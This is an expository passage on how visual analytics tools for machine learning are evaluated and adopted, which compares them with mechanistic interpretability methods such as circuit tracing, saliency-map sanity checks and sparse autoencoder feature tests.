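An earlier survey of evaluation methods by Sperrle and colleagues covered 71 papers, but nearly half tested explanation techniques in laboratory settings. Subramonyam and Hullman wanted results specific to visualization systems. They started with Yuan and colleagues' 259 papers and added 155 from a keyword search of the same venues for 2020 to 2022.

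They kept a paper only if it presented an interactive visualization for analysing machine learning, explained how people could use the tool to change some part of the process, stated design goals, and included some form of evaluation. They left out papers about trust and fairness in the later use of a model. This reduced the 414 papers to 76, from which they sampled 52. They don't explain in the paper how they chose the 52.

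The sample includes CNNVis, ActiVis, LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis, Summit, the What-If Tool and NeuroCartography. LIT is missing because the selection rules exclude tools presented at language processing conferences. Leaving out papers with no evaluation should make the field look better than it is. Every paper in the sample describes how people could change something with the tool, so it is reasonable to check whether anyone did.

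Subramonyam and Hullman spent two to three hours on each paper. For every insight a paper reported, they recorded what the user had to know beforehand, which data and model were involved, and what the user did next. They developed the categories together on five papers and then divided the sample into 27 and 25, so most of the codes depend on one person's reading. They seem to have made at least one mistake, because they describe the CNNVis expert's repair as lowering the error by 9%, but 9.43% was the error that remained after it.

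### What the 52 papers reported

| What the paper contains | Papers |
|---|---|
| A case study or usage scenario | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the system | 34 |
| A measurement of users' performance | 8 |
| An action someone actually took because of an insight | 27 |
| Such an action taken by an expert | 15 |
| Only hypothetical actions | 15 |
| No action, real or hypothetical | 10 |
| A reported effect on the model or the process of building it | 19 |

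The counts are more reliable than the printed percentages. Subramonyam and Hullman report that 82.7% of papers had an action, real or hypothetical, but the count beside it is 42, which is 80.8% of the 52 papers. The count matches their other figures of 27 papers with a real action and another 15 with only a hypothetical one.

The real actions included converting images to greyscale, removing rules from a classifier and changing the learning rate. In 12 of the 27 papers, only the researchers had acted, in case studies they had designed. Some of the hypothetical actions were precise, but others were vague, such as an expert's remark that she would use the system in future.

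Nineteen papers described or measured how an action affected the model, usually as a change in accuracy or error. The other 33 gave no concrete evidence that the system had affected a model. Some of those systems may still have led to improvements that went unreported, for example because a company kept the results private or an expert retrained a model after the paper appeared.

Eight papers measured performance. Some timed people on set tasks or counted their correct answers, and others had experts score the results of an analysis session. One used logged data to track how far an expert's corrections had improved the labels. More often, researchers treated an insight as valid because an expert had reached it. Only a couple of papers tested insights further. The Perturber paper, for example, checked whether a user's findings held for other inputs or other network architectures.

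The choice of datasets made it easier for systems to appear successful. Nine papers used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 and six used MNIST, all standard image collections that researchers have studied for years. Designers who already know a pattern in the data can keep adjusting a display until the pattern appears. Finding a known pattern is a useful check that a display works, as with the bracket language in LSTMVis, but it is weak evidence that the display will reveal something new in an engineer's own data.

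### One success and the average

Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful case study to an existence proof in mathematics, which shows that something exists but not how common it is. An expert who repairs a model with a visual analytics system shows that the system can be useful, but not that it improves work on average.

Suppose engineer $i$ needs $T_i^{\text{without}}$ hours to find a fault with her usual methods and $T_i^{\text{with}}$ hours with the system, including the time to learn it. The average saving for $n$ engineers is

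$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(T_i^{\text{without}} - T_i^{\text{with}}\right)$$

If two engineers out of ten save six hours each and the other eight lose two each, the group loses four hours in total, or an average of 24 minutes per engineer. A paper about one of the two who saved time would be accurate, but a reader who followed her example could still expect to lose time.

In a case study, researchers usually watch an expert work with the system but do not measure how long the same expert would have taken without it. Even the claim that the system helped in that one case therefore depends on a guess. The guess is fairly safe for CNNVis, because the expert said he had already tried and failed to fix the network using printed output. It is much less safe when someone learns something from a matrix of activations that a list of errors would also have shown.

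Researchers also select which cases to publish. If a system leads to something interesting in only 5% of sessions, researchers who run 20 sessions still have a 64% chance of at least one success to write about. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers generally did not explain how the researchers had chosen their examples. The LSTMVis paper was an exception. Strobelt and colleagues mention that they explored many possible analyses first, but they don't say whether they had to search that widely to find good examples.

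A user's explanation of a success may also be wrong. An engineer can test whether some training data affected her model by removing them and retraining, but she would need to test new models and data before concluding that all networks of the same type respond in the same way. A few papers called their observations speculative, but most gave no such warning. Subramonyam and Hullman found papers that cited earlier case studies as proof that visual analytics had "achieved great success" in interpreting networks. Such citations can lead readers to treat a few selected examples as an established result without any new evidence.

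### The reply from design-study methodology

Researchers who do design studies can reply that they never set out to measure an average. Their studies produce lessons about the problem and the design, as well as a finished program. Meyer and Dykes, writing about rigour in such studies, say that design researchers "aim to produce explicit and appropriately scoped expressions of knowledge claims". On this view, research can be rigorous without a controlled experiment if its claims go no further than the evidence.

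Subramonyam and Hullman accept much of this. They say many of the 52 papers resemble design studies and that it may be too early to expect replicable, general results from the field.

The reply works well for lessons about design. The ActiVis team learned that a display with a block for every operation in the network overwhelmed engineers. Another designer can use this lesson without knowing how many hours ActiVis saves, but she needs a good description of the engineers, their models and the rejected display to judge whether her own users are similar.

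It doesn't work for a paper that claims its system leads to better models. That is a claim about effects, and one selected success is too little evidence for it by both sides' standards, including Meyer and Dykes'.

The reply also does not justify leaving out details about the experts. To decide whether a design study's lessons apply to them, readers need to know who the experts were and how well the system worked for them. Many of the 52 papers gave little of this information, and in three of them the authors themselves had served as expert participants.

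Some of Subramonyam and Hullman's recommendations would fit into an ordinary design study. They want researchers to report a model's performance before and after any change prompted by the system, list all datasets and limits on scale, and explain how they chose settings for methods such as t-SNE. A before-and-after comparison can come from a single case. It would show whether the model improved, though an engineer might have made the same change without the system.

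To decide whether a new system is worth an afternoon of learning, a model builder needs to know how often it helps people like her and how much time it takes from those it doesn't help. A design study can describe such people in detail, but it can't provide those numbers. Subramonyam and Hullman present their recommendations as tentative because nobody has yet tested whether better documentation would lead to more useful systems.

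### What had changed by 2026

Later surveys show a change in what people do with the systems, but they don't show whether researchers now evaluate them better. Xing and colleagues started with 255 papers presented at IEEE VIS between 2016 and 2025. They removed surveys, purely empirical studies, papers that applied machine learning only to problems in other fields, and papers without human interaction in the machine learning process. This left 184 papers, although their abstract mentions more than 200. Two people independently coded 41 papers as a check and agreed on about 94% of the codes.

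They use the phrase "knowledge injection" for what happens when a person studies a display and then changes the data, the model or a prompt. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Action reported in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out through the system | 111 | 60.3% |
| Carried out elsewhere, for example in code | 23 | 12.5% |
| Only envisioned | 22 | 12.0% |
| None | 28 | 15.2% |

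In total, 134 papers (73%) reported a concrete action, compared with 27 of 52 (52%) in Subramonyam and Hullman's sample. This difference doesn't show that practice improved, because the two teams defined and coded actions differently, drew on different venues, and covered many of the same years.

Xing and colleagues' own comparison over time is more useful, though its figures are approximate. They describe the share of papers with actions carried out through the system as "moderate" for 2016 to 2018 and about 65% or more for 2022 to 2025. The share for the whole decade was 60.3%, so the rise can't have been very large unless most of the papers are recent. If half were recent and their share was 65%, the share for the earlier half would have been about 56%.

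Part of the increase may come from language models. Editing a prompt first appeared as a reported action after 2022, and it takes much less effort than retraining a network. A paper can therefore report a completed action more easily than before, even if its display is no more helpful than earlier ones.

The systems also support some stages of work much better than others. Of 118 papers about developing models, 95 displayed results from the evaluation stage, but only 33 displayed information from data preparation. The most common action was adjusting training settings such as the learning rate, which users did in 39 cases, compared with 20 in which they edited the data. Xing and colleagues think the field focuses too much on symptoms, such as poor test scores, and too little on causes in the data. Even among 36 systems for labelling, 22 showed neither the correct labels nor the model's predictions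 directly.

Xing and colleagues say their survey provides "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. Their counts can't support this, because the survey recorded whether someone acted, not whether the action helped. An engineer who changed the learning rate and made her model worse would count the same as one who made her model better. Xing and colleagues themselves list as an open problem how to find out whether systems that only explain a model lead to better models later.

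Neither Xing and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues counted how many papers measured users' performance, so their surveys have no newer figure to compare with the eight out of 52. The two most recent systems with user tests were evaluated differently. Li and colleagues evaluated ConceptViz mainly through students' ratings, while Kim and colleagues compared the experts who used DECODE with a set of fixed rules on the same features.

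Wu and colleagues studied which parts of a model researchers display. They filtered 1,052 papers from IEEE VAST and, from 2021 on, IEEE VIS by keyword, then kept only those that two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and ChatGPT-5.1, both classified as relevant. When tested on papers that people had already labelled, this method accepted 33, of which 31 were relevant. The final set contained 128 papers from 2010 to 2024, and language models also coded the figures for 82 of them.

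Almost all the papers (93.8%) displayed a model's outputs. Fewer displayed a model's structure or the temporary values inside it, but these papers had more citations for their age. Wu and colleagues calculated this by dividing each paper's citations by its age in years, counting both the year of publication and 2026, so a 2017 paper with 100 citations scores 10.

They also found that work on internal mechanisms became more common after 2017 and then declined in recent years. The yearly figures are uncertain because the set contains only 11 to 16 papers for most years after 2016. In a year with 12 papers, one paper changes a share by about 8 percentage points. But the decline fits an estimate by Xing and colleagues that systems for people who use finished models rose from about 10% of papers in 2016–2018 to about 30% in 2022–2025. Someone who prompts a finished language model can compare its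 answers without looking at its activations, so a system for such users need not show internal mechanisms.

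## How the methods differ from machine-learning interpretability research

While visualization researchers published fewer displays of networks' internal mechanisms, some machine-learning researchers made those mechanisms their main subject. They call their field mechanistic interpretability and try to describe the steps of a network's computation in terms people can understand. They study the same activations, attention weights and sparse autoencoder features that visual analytics systems display, and some people have worked in both fields. But the two groups tend to start from different questions and accept different evidence.

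### Users' tasks and claims about models

Visualization researchers usually begin a project by asking experts what a system should do. They did so in 40 of the 52 papers that Subramonyam and Hullman read. Researchers built ActiVis, for instance, because Facebook engineers needed to compare examples.

Interpretability researchers more often begin with a claim about a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", but it could have memorized a similar sentence without working out that Dallas is in Texas. They found evidence of both a shortcut and two-step reasoning. When they suppressed the model's features for Texas and activated its features for California, the answer changed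 to "Sacramento". This finding is about Claude, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone continues to use their software.

Neither community keeps strictly to its pattern. Hohman and colleagues took Summit's goals from the literature, and their best-known result, about hands in pictures of tench, is a claim about a network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which presented the method behind the Dallas result, includes an interactive interface among the method's main parts. The researchers needed one because their graphs often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, even after an algorithm has removed most of them. But they use the interface to help reach findings about models, whereas Hohman and colleagues list Summit itself as their first contribution.

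### Working backwards from an output

Summit and circuit tracing both produce displays called attribution graphs. Summit links channels by counting how often one strongly influenced another across the photos in a class. Circuit tracing explains a single output for a single prompt, and it takes more steps because a language model's neurons are hard to interpret.

Each layer of a transformer usually contains a block of ordinary neurons as well as its attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for these blocks, a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts what a block will output from what goes into it, so it can take over the block's computation:

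$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}) \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the vector that layer $\ell$ receives, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the substitute's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the block. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The sum makes the transcoder "cross-layer", because a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of every later one.

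Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. It predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of their test prompts, which excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

The researchers therefore correct the substitute for the prompt they want to explain. They add the difference between each block's real and predicted output as an "error node", and they copy the original model's attention weights. The corrected substitute then produces exactly the same output as the original. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

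With the attention weights and a few scaling factors held fixed, the total input to each feature is a plain sum. The edge from an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. The edges that lead into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, much as the word attributions in the toy question classifier added up to the lead of one label over the other.

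A program then prunes the graph. It rescales the edges into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, and calculates how much each node influences the output along all paths. It keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of this influence, which typically removes nine in ten nodes.

The toy fish network shows what changes when a graph starts from the output. This network needs no substitute because it consists only of sums. If its score for "tench" is the value of Fish, which is 2 × Scales + Fingers, the contributions to the score are:

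| Photo | Scales | Fingers | Held fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Held fish, which ranked highest in Summit's graph, drops out, and Scales, which Summit left out, contributes most in two of the three photos.

The drawback is that every photo needs its own graph, whereas Summit condenses a whole class into one. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across all prompts. They succeeded for simple addition but found most other connections hard to understand. One reason is that the calculated connection between two features can be strong even if no text ever activates both.

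The last step before testing relies on human judgement. The researchers read texts that activate the remaining features, label the features, and group those that play similar roles. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough.

### Testing the graph for 36 + 59

Visualization papers usually rely on case studies, while mechanistic interpretability researchers prefer tests that change something inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) includes a table of the strengths and limitations of 13 techniques. The table lists "no causal guarantees" as a limitation of probing, which trains a small classifier to read information from activations. The only technique under "validation" is a formal method for checking whether a proposed mechanism matches the model's causal structure, and none of the 13 is a user study.

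Ameisen and colleagues tested their method on the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly. In the graph, the calculation follows two main routes. Features on the first route represent a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and they activate a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. Features on the second route represent the rough size of the two numbers and activate a feature for sums near 92. Together, the routes lead to 95.

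To check this, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features' activations in the original model. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact. Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. If that explanation were right, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that the last digit and the rough size have separate routes, but the researchers couldn't reliably predict which digit would come out.

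An intervention like this is a much stronger test than anything Hohman and colleagues report for Summit, but it can look more conclusive than it is. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, and they generally chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. Within that range, their procedure blocks indirect effects, so some of the agreement between the results and the graph is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

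In a broader test of the method, Ameisen and colleagues compared how much one feature influenced another in the graph with what happened in the original model when they switched the earlier feature off. The rank correlation was 0.72. When they made the same changes in the corrected substitute and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but grew less similar over subsequent layers. So the graph is a fairly good guide to which features matter, but a poor guide to the exact effects of a change many layers later.

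They describe several cases in which the graphs fail:

- **Attention.** A text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the name came from earlier in the text but not why the model looked there, because the method copies the attention weights without explaining them.
- **Missing features.** When the researchers gave Claude a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, which nobody can interpret. They couldn't trace why the model refused.
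- **Inactive features.** The graph shows only active features. A model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features, and these would not appear.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem with attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their method explains attention patterns through the features involved and adds the explanation to the graph.

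Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases "existence proofs", and Subramonyam and Hullman make the same comparison for case studies in visualization. So even with interventions, the published cases are still selected successes. But readers can use the estimate to judge roughly how often to expect a useful graph, and visualization papers rarely give such a figure.

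In one case, Lindsey and colleagues also tested a finding from a single example on a larger sample. They had found that features for a rhyming word are sometimes active in Claude before it starts the line that will end with that word. When they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 random poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. This figure measures how well the intervention works, not how often Claude plans ahead without it. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

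### Tests that an explanation can pass and still mislead

Machine-learning researchers had reasons to distrust attractive pictures well before circuit tracing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps that mark the pixels most important to an image classifier. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change when the trained weights are replaced.

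Simple gradient maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's higher layers, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines of objects, hardly changed. They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which also draws convincing outlines but doesn't use a trained network. They also tested networks trained with shuffled labels, and again some methods produced maps much like those of a properly trained network.

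Someone shown the crisp outlines would have had little reason to doubt them, and an expert in a case study might well have praised them. But passing the test shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights, and a heatmap that changes completely when the weights are random could still mark the wrong pixels for the trained network.

Metrics for sparse autoencoder features have a similar gap. The usual score measures how well a language model can use a feature's label to predict where the feature will be active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) instead tests whether a feature responds to other texts similar to those that activate it. A feature might be active only on harmful requests but fail to activate on half of them.

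For each feature, researchers collected 15 texts that activated it. A language model then wrote ten similar texts without seeing any label, and the researchers counted how many of these activated the feature. Among 1,347 features from Gemma-2-2b with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on no more than five of the ten new texts, including 23 that activated on no more than two.

To test whether the new texts were just bad imitations, people checked some of them without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. The features had therefore failed to activate on good imitations.

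Only about 6% of the highly rated features did this badly, so the result doesn't justify dismissing all feature labels. But Tian and colleagues had excluded 79% of their original sample, mostly features that were too rare or that stopped responding when the texts were shortened, and the remaining features may be unusually simple. They also found that sensitivity falls as the dictionary grows, although larger dictionaries do better on reconstruction and on the usual interpretability score. A researcher who relied on those two scores would choose the larger dictionary without noticing its lower sensitivity.

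A user of ConceptViz could have this problem too. Even a feature that steers the model well may not be active every time the concept appears, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

### What happens when people use the explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use explanations of simpler models. They observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. The participants used two common tools. One fits a model that adds up a separate effect for each property of a person, such as age, then plots each effect. The other, SHAP, divides a prediction among the properties that contributed to it.

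The data came from a census, and the task was to predict who had a high income. Before the sessions, Kaur and colleagues planted faults that are common in real datasets. For instance, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values. The model learned to associate being 38 with a high income, and the plot had a sharp spike at that age.

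The spike would have made a careful reader suspect the data. One participant noticed it and couldn't explain it, but accepted it because the plot showed it so clearly. Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Some took the existence of an explanation as a sign that the model was ready to use.

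No test of faithfulness would have found this problem, because the model did treat 38 as special and the plot showed this correctly. People drew the wrong conclusion from the plot, which researchers can discover only by watching people or asking them. The same is true of the order effect in DECODE, where an expert who read the labels before the texts rejected some labels too quickly.

User studies have the opposite weakness, because they don't test whether an explanation matches what the network does. Participants may understand a heatmap and enjoy using it even though it would look the same for an untrained network. The online workers who judged NeuroCartography's groups, for example, had no way of knowing whether the network used those groups. An explanation can also come from the model itself. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the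 1, as taught in school. A user would probably find that answer clear and convincing, but the graph shows a different procedure.

It's also difficult to tell from a user study why people get better results with a system. The reason may be a better algorithm, the users' own expertise, or the repeated exchange between users and the algorithm. *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues, 2020) calls this the attribution problem. Researchers can test the parts separately, but doing so removes the exchange, from which users often gain their insights.

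A system may also work poorly even if each of its parts scores well. Boukhelifa and colleagues cite research in which an update made a model more accurate but led to worse joint decisions with users, because the model no longer behaved as users expected. They suggest comparing systems on several measures, such as accuracy, time and the quality of insights, since doing better on one may mean doing worse on another.

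Experimenters could also combine the two kinds of test. They could give some engineers a correct attribution graph and others a scrambled one, then ask both groups to predict how switching off a feature will change the model's answer. If both groups feel equally confident, a graph is persuasive whether or not it is correct. If the engineers with the correct graph also predict better, they have learned something true about the model.

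### What other researchers can reuse

Hohman and colleagues published Summit's code, data and finished graphs, but anyone who wanted to study another network would have to compute new graphs. Visualization researchers also pass on design lessons, which other designers can apply without running the original code.

In machine-learning research, the reusable part is more often a procedure. The inventor of a new heatmap method can apply Adebayo's randomization test to it without recruiting any users. For circuit tracing, the open library *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, computes the graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users change features to test the result. It works on models for which someone has already trained transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training them would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and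 about 3,840 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

Anyone can obtain InceptionV1 and check the claim about tench. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment in which Claude adds 36 and 59, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights, but they can apply the same method to open models.

The division between systems and procedures is loose. LIT works with many models, and the circuit-tracer library includes the visual interface that Anthropic's researchers used for their papers.

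### Distill, PAIR and researchers in both fields

The two communities shared an outlet in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal that launched in 2017 and stopped publishing regularly in 2021. Its founders included Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher, and Shan Carter, who had made interactive graphics at *The New York Times*. Readers could manipulate the figures in its articles to test a claim on other examples. *Distill* published the guide to t-SNE by Wattenberg and colleagues, which let readers adjust the clusters.

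*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) was one of *Distill*'s best-known articles. Olah and Carter wrote it with several others, including Arvind Satyanarayan, a visualization researcher. They combined synthetic images of what neurons respond to with attribution scores, and grouped neurons within a layer so that readers had fewer things to look at. Hohman and colleagues name the article and CNNVis as inspirations for the design of Summit's graph. Olah and Carter later joined Anthropic and co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, which presents attribution graphs of language models.

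Google's PAIR group brought the two fields together. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, visualization researchers who helped found the group, contributed to TCAV, as did James Wexler, who led the What-If Tool. TCAV measures how much a concept such as stripes matters to a prediction such as "zebra". Researchers train a simple classifier to separate the activations for striped images from those for other images. This gives a direction for "striped", and they then calculate whether a small step in that direction raises the score for "zebra". Been Kim, TCAV's lead author, also co-wrote the sanity checks for saliency maps.

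Adam Pearce made interactive articles at PAIR before becoming one of the main contributors to *Circuit Tracing*, and Wattenberg commented on an early version of the manuscript. The experiments on addition show how much a suitable display can help this research. At first, the team labelled features by reading texts that activated them, and thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5 because a 5 often came next.

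They then drew each feature's activation on a square grid, with one number from 0 to 99 along each side and a cell for each of the 10,000 pairs. A feature for sums ending in 5 would produce diagonal stripes, since 1 + 4, 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 lie on a diagonal. The feature they had mislabelled produced a regular pattern of separate dots, because it responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

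## How far model builders adopted the tools

Anthropic's researchers drew the grid of sums for their own experiments, so it had users as soon as it existed. The designers of LSTMVis and Summit had to persuade strangers to try their systems, and it is much harder to find out how many did. Part of the difficulty is that "adoption" can mean at least five things:

| Meaning | Example | What the example leaves open |
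|---|---|---|
| Availability | Facebook's engineers could open ActiVis from the company's machine-learning platform | Whether they did |
| Visits | About 5,600 people visited the LSTMVis website in a week | Whether they had a model to analyse |
| Installation | More than 95 people copied the LSTMVis code | Whether they ran it |
| Repeated use | Google employees worked with a prototype of the What-If Tool for two to three weeks | Whether they continued after the study |
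| Effect on a model | A researcher found and fixed a bug with the What-If Tool | How often this happens |

A low number in one row doesn't rule out a high number in a later row. For example, people can use Summit in a browser without installing anything.

### Visits, stars and downloads

The LSTMVis site had 5,600 visitors in the first seven days after the system's release in June 2016. Strobelt and colleagues had advertised it on social media, including Twitter and Reddit, which brought in about a third of that week's traffic. After 300 days the site had recorded about 19,500 page views, a figure that can't be compared directly with the number of visitors because one visitor can view several pages. Only about 10% of users tried the demo, while the rest just read about LSTMVis or watched the video. If that share held in the first week, about 560 people tried the demo that week.

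Over the same 300 days, about 400 people starred the code on GitHub, and more than 95 forked it, making a personal copy they could modify. Strobelt and colleagues consider this reasonable interest in such a specialized tool. But starring takes one click, and people often do it to bookmark code. A fork is slightly better evidence of use, although people can fork code without running it or run it without forking it.

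The figures for Seq2Seq-Vis cover only the first two months after its release, when Strobelt and colleagues counted more than 5,500 page views and 156 stars. Visitors most often asked for a connection to other machine-learning frameworks, so some probably had models they couldn't load.

Package downloads are no better as a measure of use, because automated systems generate many of them. A company's test server that reinstalls LIT 50 times a day, whenever an engineer changes some code, would add about 1,500 downloads a month even if nobody at the company ever opened the interface. Downloads can also undercount users, since one engineer can install LIT on a server and send the link to thirty colleagues. The long gap since LIT's December 2024 release suggests that development has slowed, but people may still be using the version they have.

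A count of users, such as the 400 or more that LLM Comparator gained in three months, is more informative, but it doesn't show how often each person used the system.

The best evidence that outsiders used LSTMVis comes from three of their own projects. Strobelt and colleagues name one team that used it to understand a model of business processes and another that used it in experiments on vague language in websites' privacy policies. The third project belongs to the genomics researcher who contacted them. In each one, somebody used the system to work on a question about their own data, though three projects may seem very few next to 5,600 visitors.

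### Tools inside software that engineers already use

Engineers who wanted to try LSTMVis had to install it and convert their data. Google spared engineers much of this work with TensorBoard, the visual front end of TensorFlow. Engineers open TensorBoard to follow a training run, and its other displays are in the same browser window. The graph view draws the model's operations as connected boxes, which users can open to see the operations inside. The Embedding Projector plots a model's vectors using methods such as PCA and t-SNE.

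There is some direct evidence that model builders used TensorBoard in their daily work. The Google employees whom Wexler and colleagues recruited to try the What-If Tool were all already using TensorBoard to monitor their TensorFlow models. This doesn't show how many used the graph view or the Embedding Projector, because an engineer can monitor a model's loss for months without opening either. Everyone who installs TensorBoard gets the graph view, so installation figures don't show how many people use it.

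The What-If Tool was also released as a TensorBoard dashboard that needs no separate installation. Wexler and colleagues at first hoped to reach journalists and activists too, but found that users needed a trained model and a dataset, so in practice the audience was people with some machine-learning experience. More than 70 people attended a public workshop at Harvard, but this mostly shows curiosity, since the organizers gave them ready-made demonstrations to run.

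Two of the published case studies provide much stronger evidence, because they describe faults in real models. In one, a researcher at a large technology company loaded a production model and 2,000 examples into the What-If Tool. The researcher opened partial dependence plots, which show how a prediction changes as one input varies. For one input that should have mattered, the line was flat in every example. The researcher then read the code, and found and fixed a bug that had kept this input from reaching the model in production for some time.

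In the other case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a patient's later health measurement from an earlier one. The first version almost always predicted higher values than the second. The engineer plotted the training data and saw that the later measurement was almost always higher than the earlier one in the first version's data, but not in the second's. The code that prepared the first version's data had swapped the two measurements. The engineer said the model "was just solving a different problem", and its test scores had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the test data.

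These cases show that visual analysis can lead to bug fixes in industry. But Wexler and colleagues chose the cases and don't say how many other users found nothing. Both bugs were in the code that supplied a neural network's inputs, not in the network itself, and a matrix of activations would have been an indirect way to look for them.

ActiVis also had the advantage of being part of Facebook's machine-learning platform, which more than a quarter of the company's engineering team used in 2016. That figure doesn't measure how many of them opened ActiVis. People outside the company would need results from the longer study that its designers planned to know whether engineers kept using ActiVis after the one-hour sessions, and whether their models got better.

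### What kept practitioners away

Interviews with practitioners help explain why an available tool can have few users. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) report on 22 interviews, averaging 52 minutes, with people who work with machine learning in fields such as banking and healthcare.

When discussing neural networks, most participants wanted better tools for understanding how a model reaches its predictions, but many had trouble fitting interpretability tools into their work. They said that academics rarely turned their methods into robust software, that tools couldn't adapt to a company's own systems, and that some couldn't handle the amount of data. La Rosa and colleagues described much the same problem from the designers' side when they complained about missing standard interfaces.

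Many tools also didn't match the task. Participants often needed to compare models, such as an old version with a new one, but Hong and colleagues found very little support for this. They name one notable exception, Uber's Manifold, which Wexler and colleagues say people have used on production models. ActiVis shows the inside of only one model at a time.

Another gap appears once a model is in use. One participant said that engineers ask how to test and debug a model continuously, and that existing tools "really really fall short" there. A data engineer recalled the "grueling" work of finding out whether a problem came from the data scientist's model or from the system around it. Engineers can't determine this with LSTMVis or Seq2Seq-Vis, which show only the model.

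The interviews can't show how common each obstacle is, since 22 people are too few and most were data scientists with a technical background. But Bäuerle, Cabrera and colleagues (2022) found similar obstacles at Apple when they interviewed nine employees for *Symphony* about why people rarely used the available interfaces for machine learning. They count ActiVis and the What-If Tool among such interfaces.

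All nine participants could think of uses for such interfaces, but one said that "right now, we basically have no tools". Another checked images by looking through icons in a file browser. Time was a major reason for not using such tools. Many systems require users to convert their data into a particular format first, and one participant wouldn't immediately use anything that took "longer than 5-10 minutes". By comparison, Tenney and colleagues estimated in their LIT paper that switching tools or adapting a method from research code can take days.

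Five of the nine said they didn't use these interfaces because the tools weren't available where they worked. Many data scientists work in computational notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. If a plot takes one line of code in the notebook, a separate website has to offer much more to be worth the trouble.

Engineers also have to repeat the setup work when the model changes. Suppose an engineer spends four hours connecting a display to her model and then saves 15 minutes on each analysis. She needs 16 analyses to get her time back. If she switches to a different kind of network after ten and has to connect the display again, she has lost time overall. Such switches were common in deep learning. People who had set up LSTMVis for a recurrent network in 2016 often had a transformer to analyse a few years later, and the tool's method for selecting hidden states did not suit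 transformers.

Research groups can remove some of these obstacles, but the work rarely leads to a new paper. For example, students testing the LSTMVis code first had to install a separate package, NodeJS, and Strobelt and colleagues then added the necessary files to their download. Someone has to keep doing such work for years as other software changes. Even a large company may stop, as PAIR did when it archived LLM Comparator's public code within about two and a half years of presenting the system.

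### Displays that work inside a notebook

Bäuerle and colleagues, including Fred Hohman, who had led the work on Summit, responded to the interviews by building Symphony, a set of displays that work in notebooks and on web pages. The team also held design sessions with 31 people from ten teams at Apple and made 11 displays, including lists of examples, confusion matrices, maps of a model's vectors and a search for near-duplicates.

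Each display reads the same table, with one row per example, so users can pass in data they already have in the notebook. The displays share one selection, which the user's code can also read and change. An engineer can circle a group of images on a map, fetch the list with one line of Python and delete those images from the dataset. In an ordinary dashboard, she would have to export the list or write it down. She can also save the displays as a web page for colleagues who don't write code.

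The What-If Tool also has a notebook version, and developers can call LIT's analysis methods from a notebook without opening its interface. In Symphony, users can choose individual displays and combine them. Developers can add new displays, as they can with LIT, but only if they know web programming.

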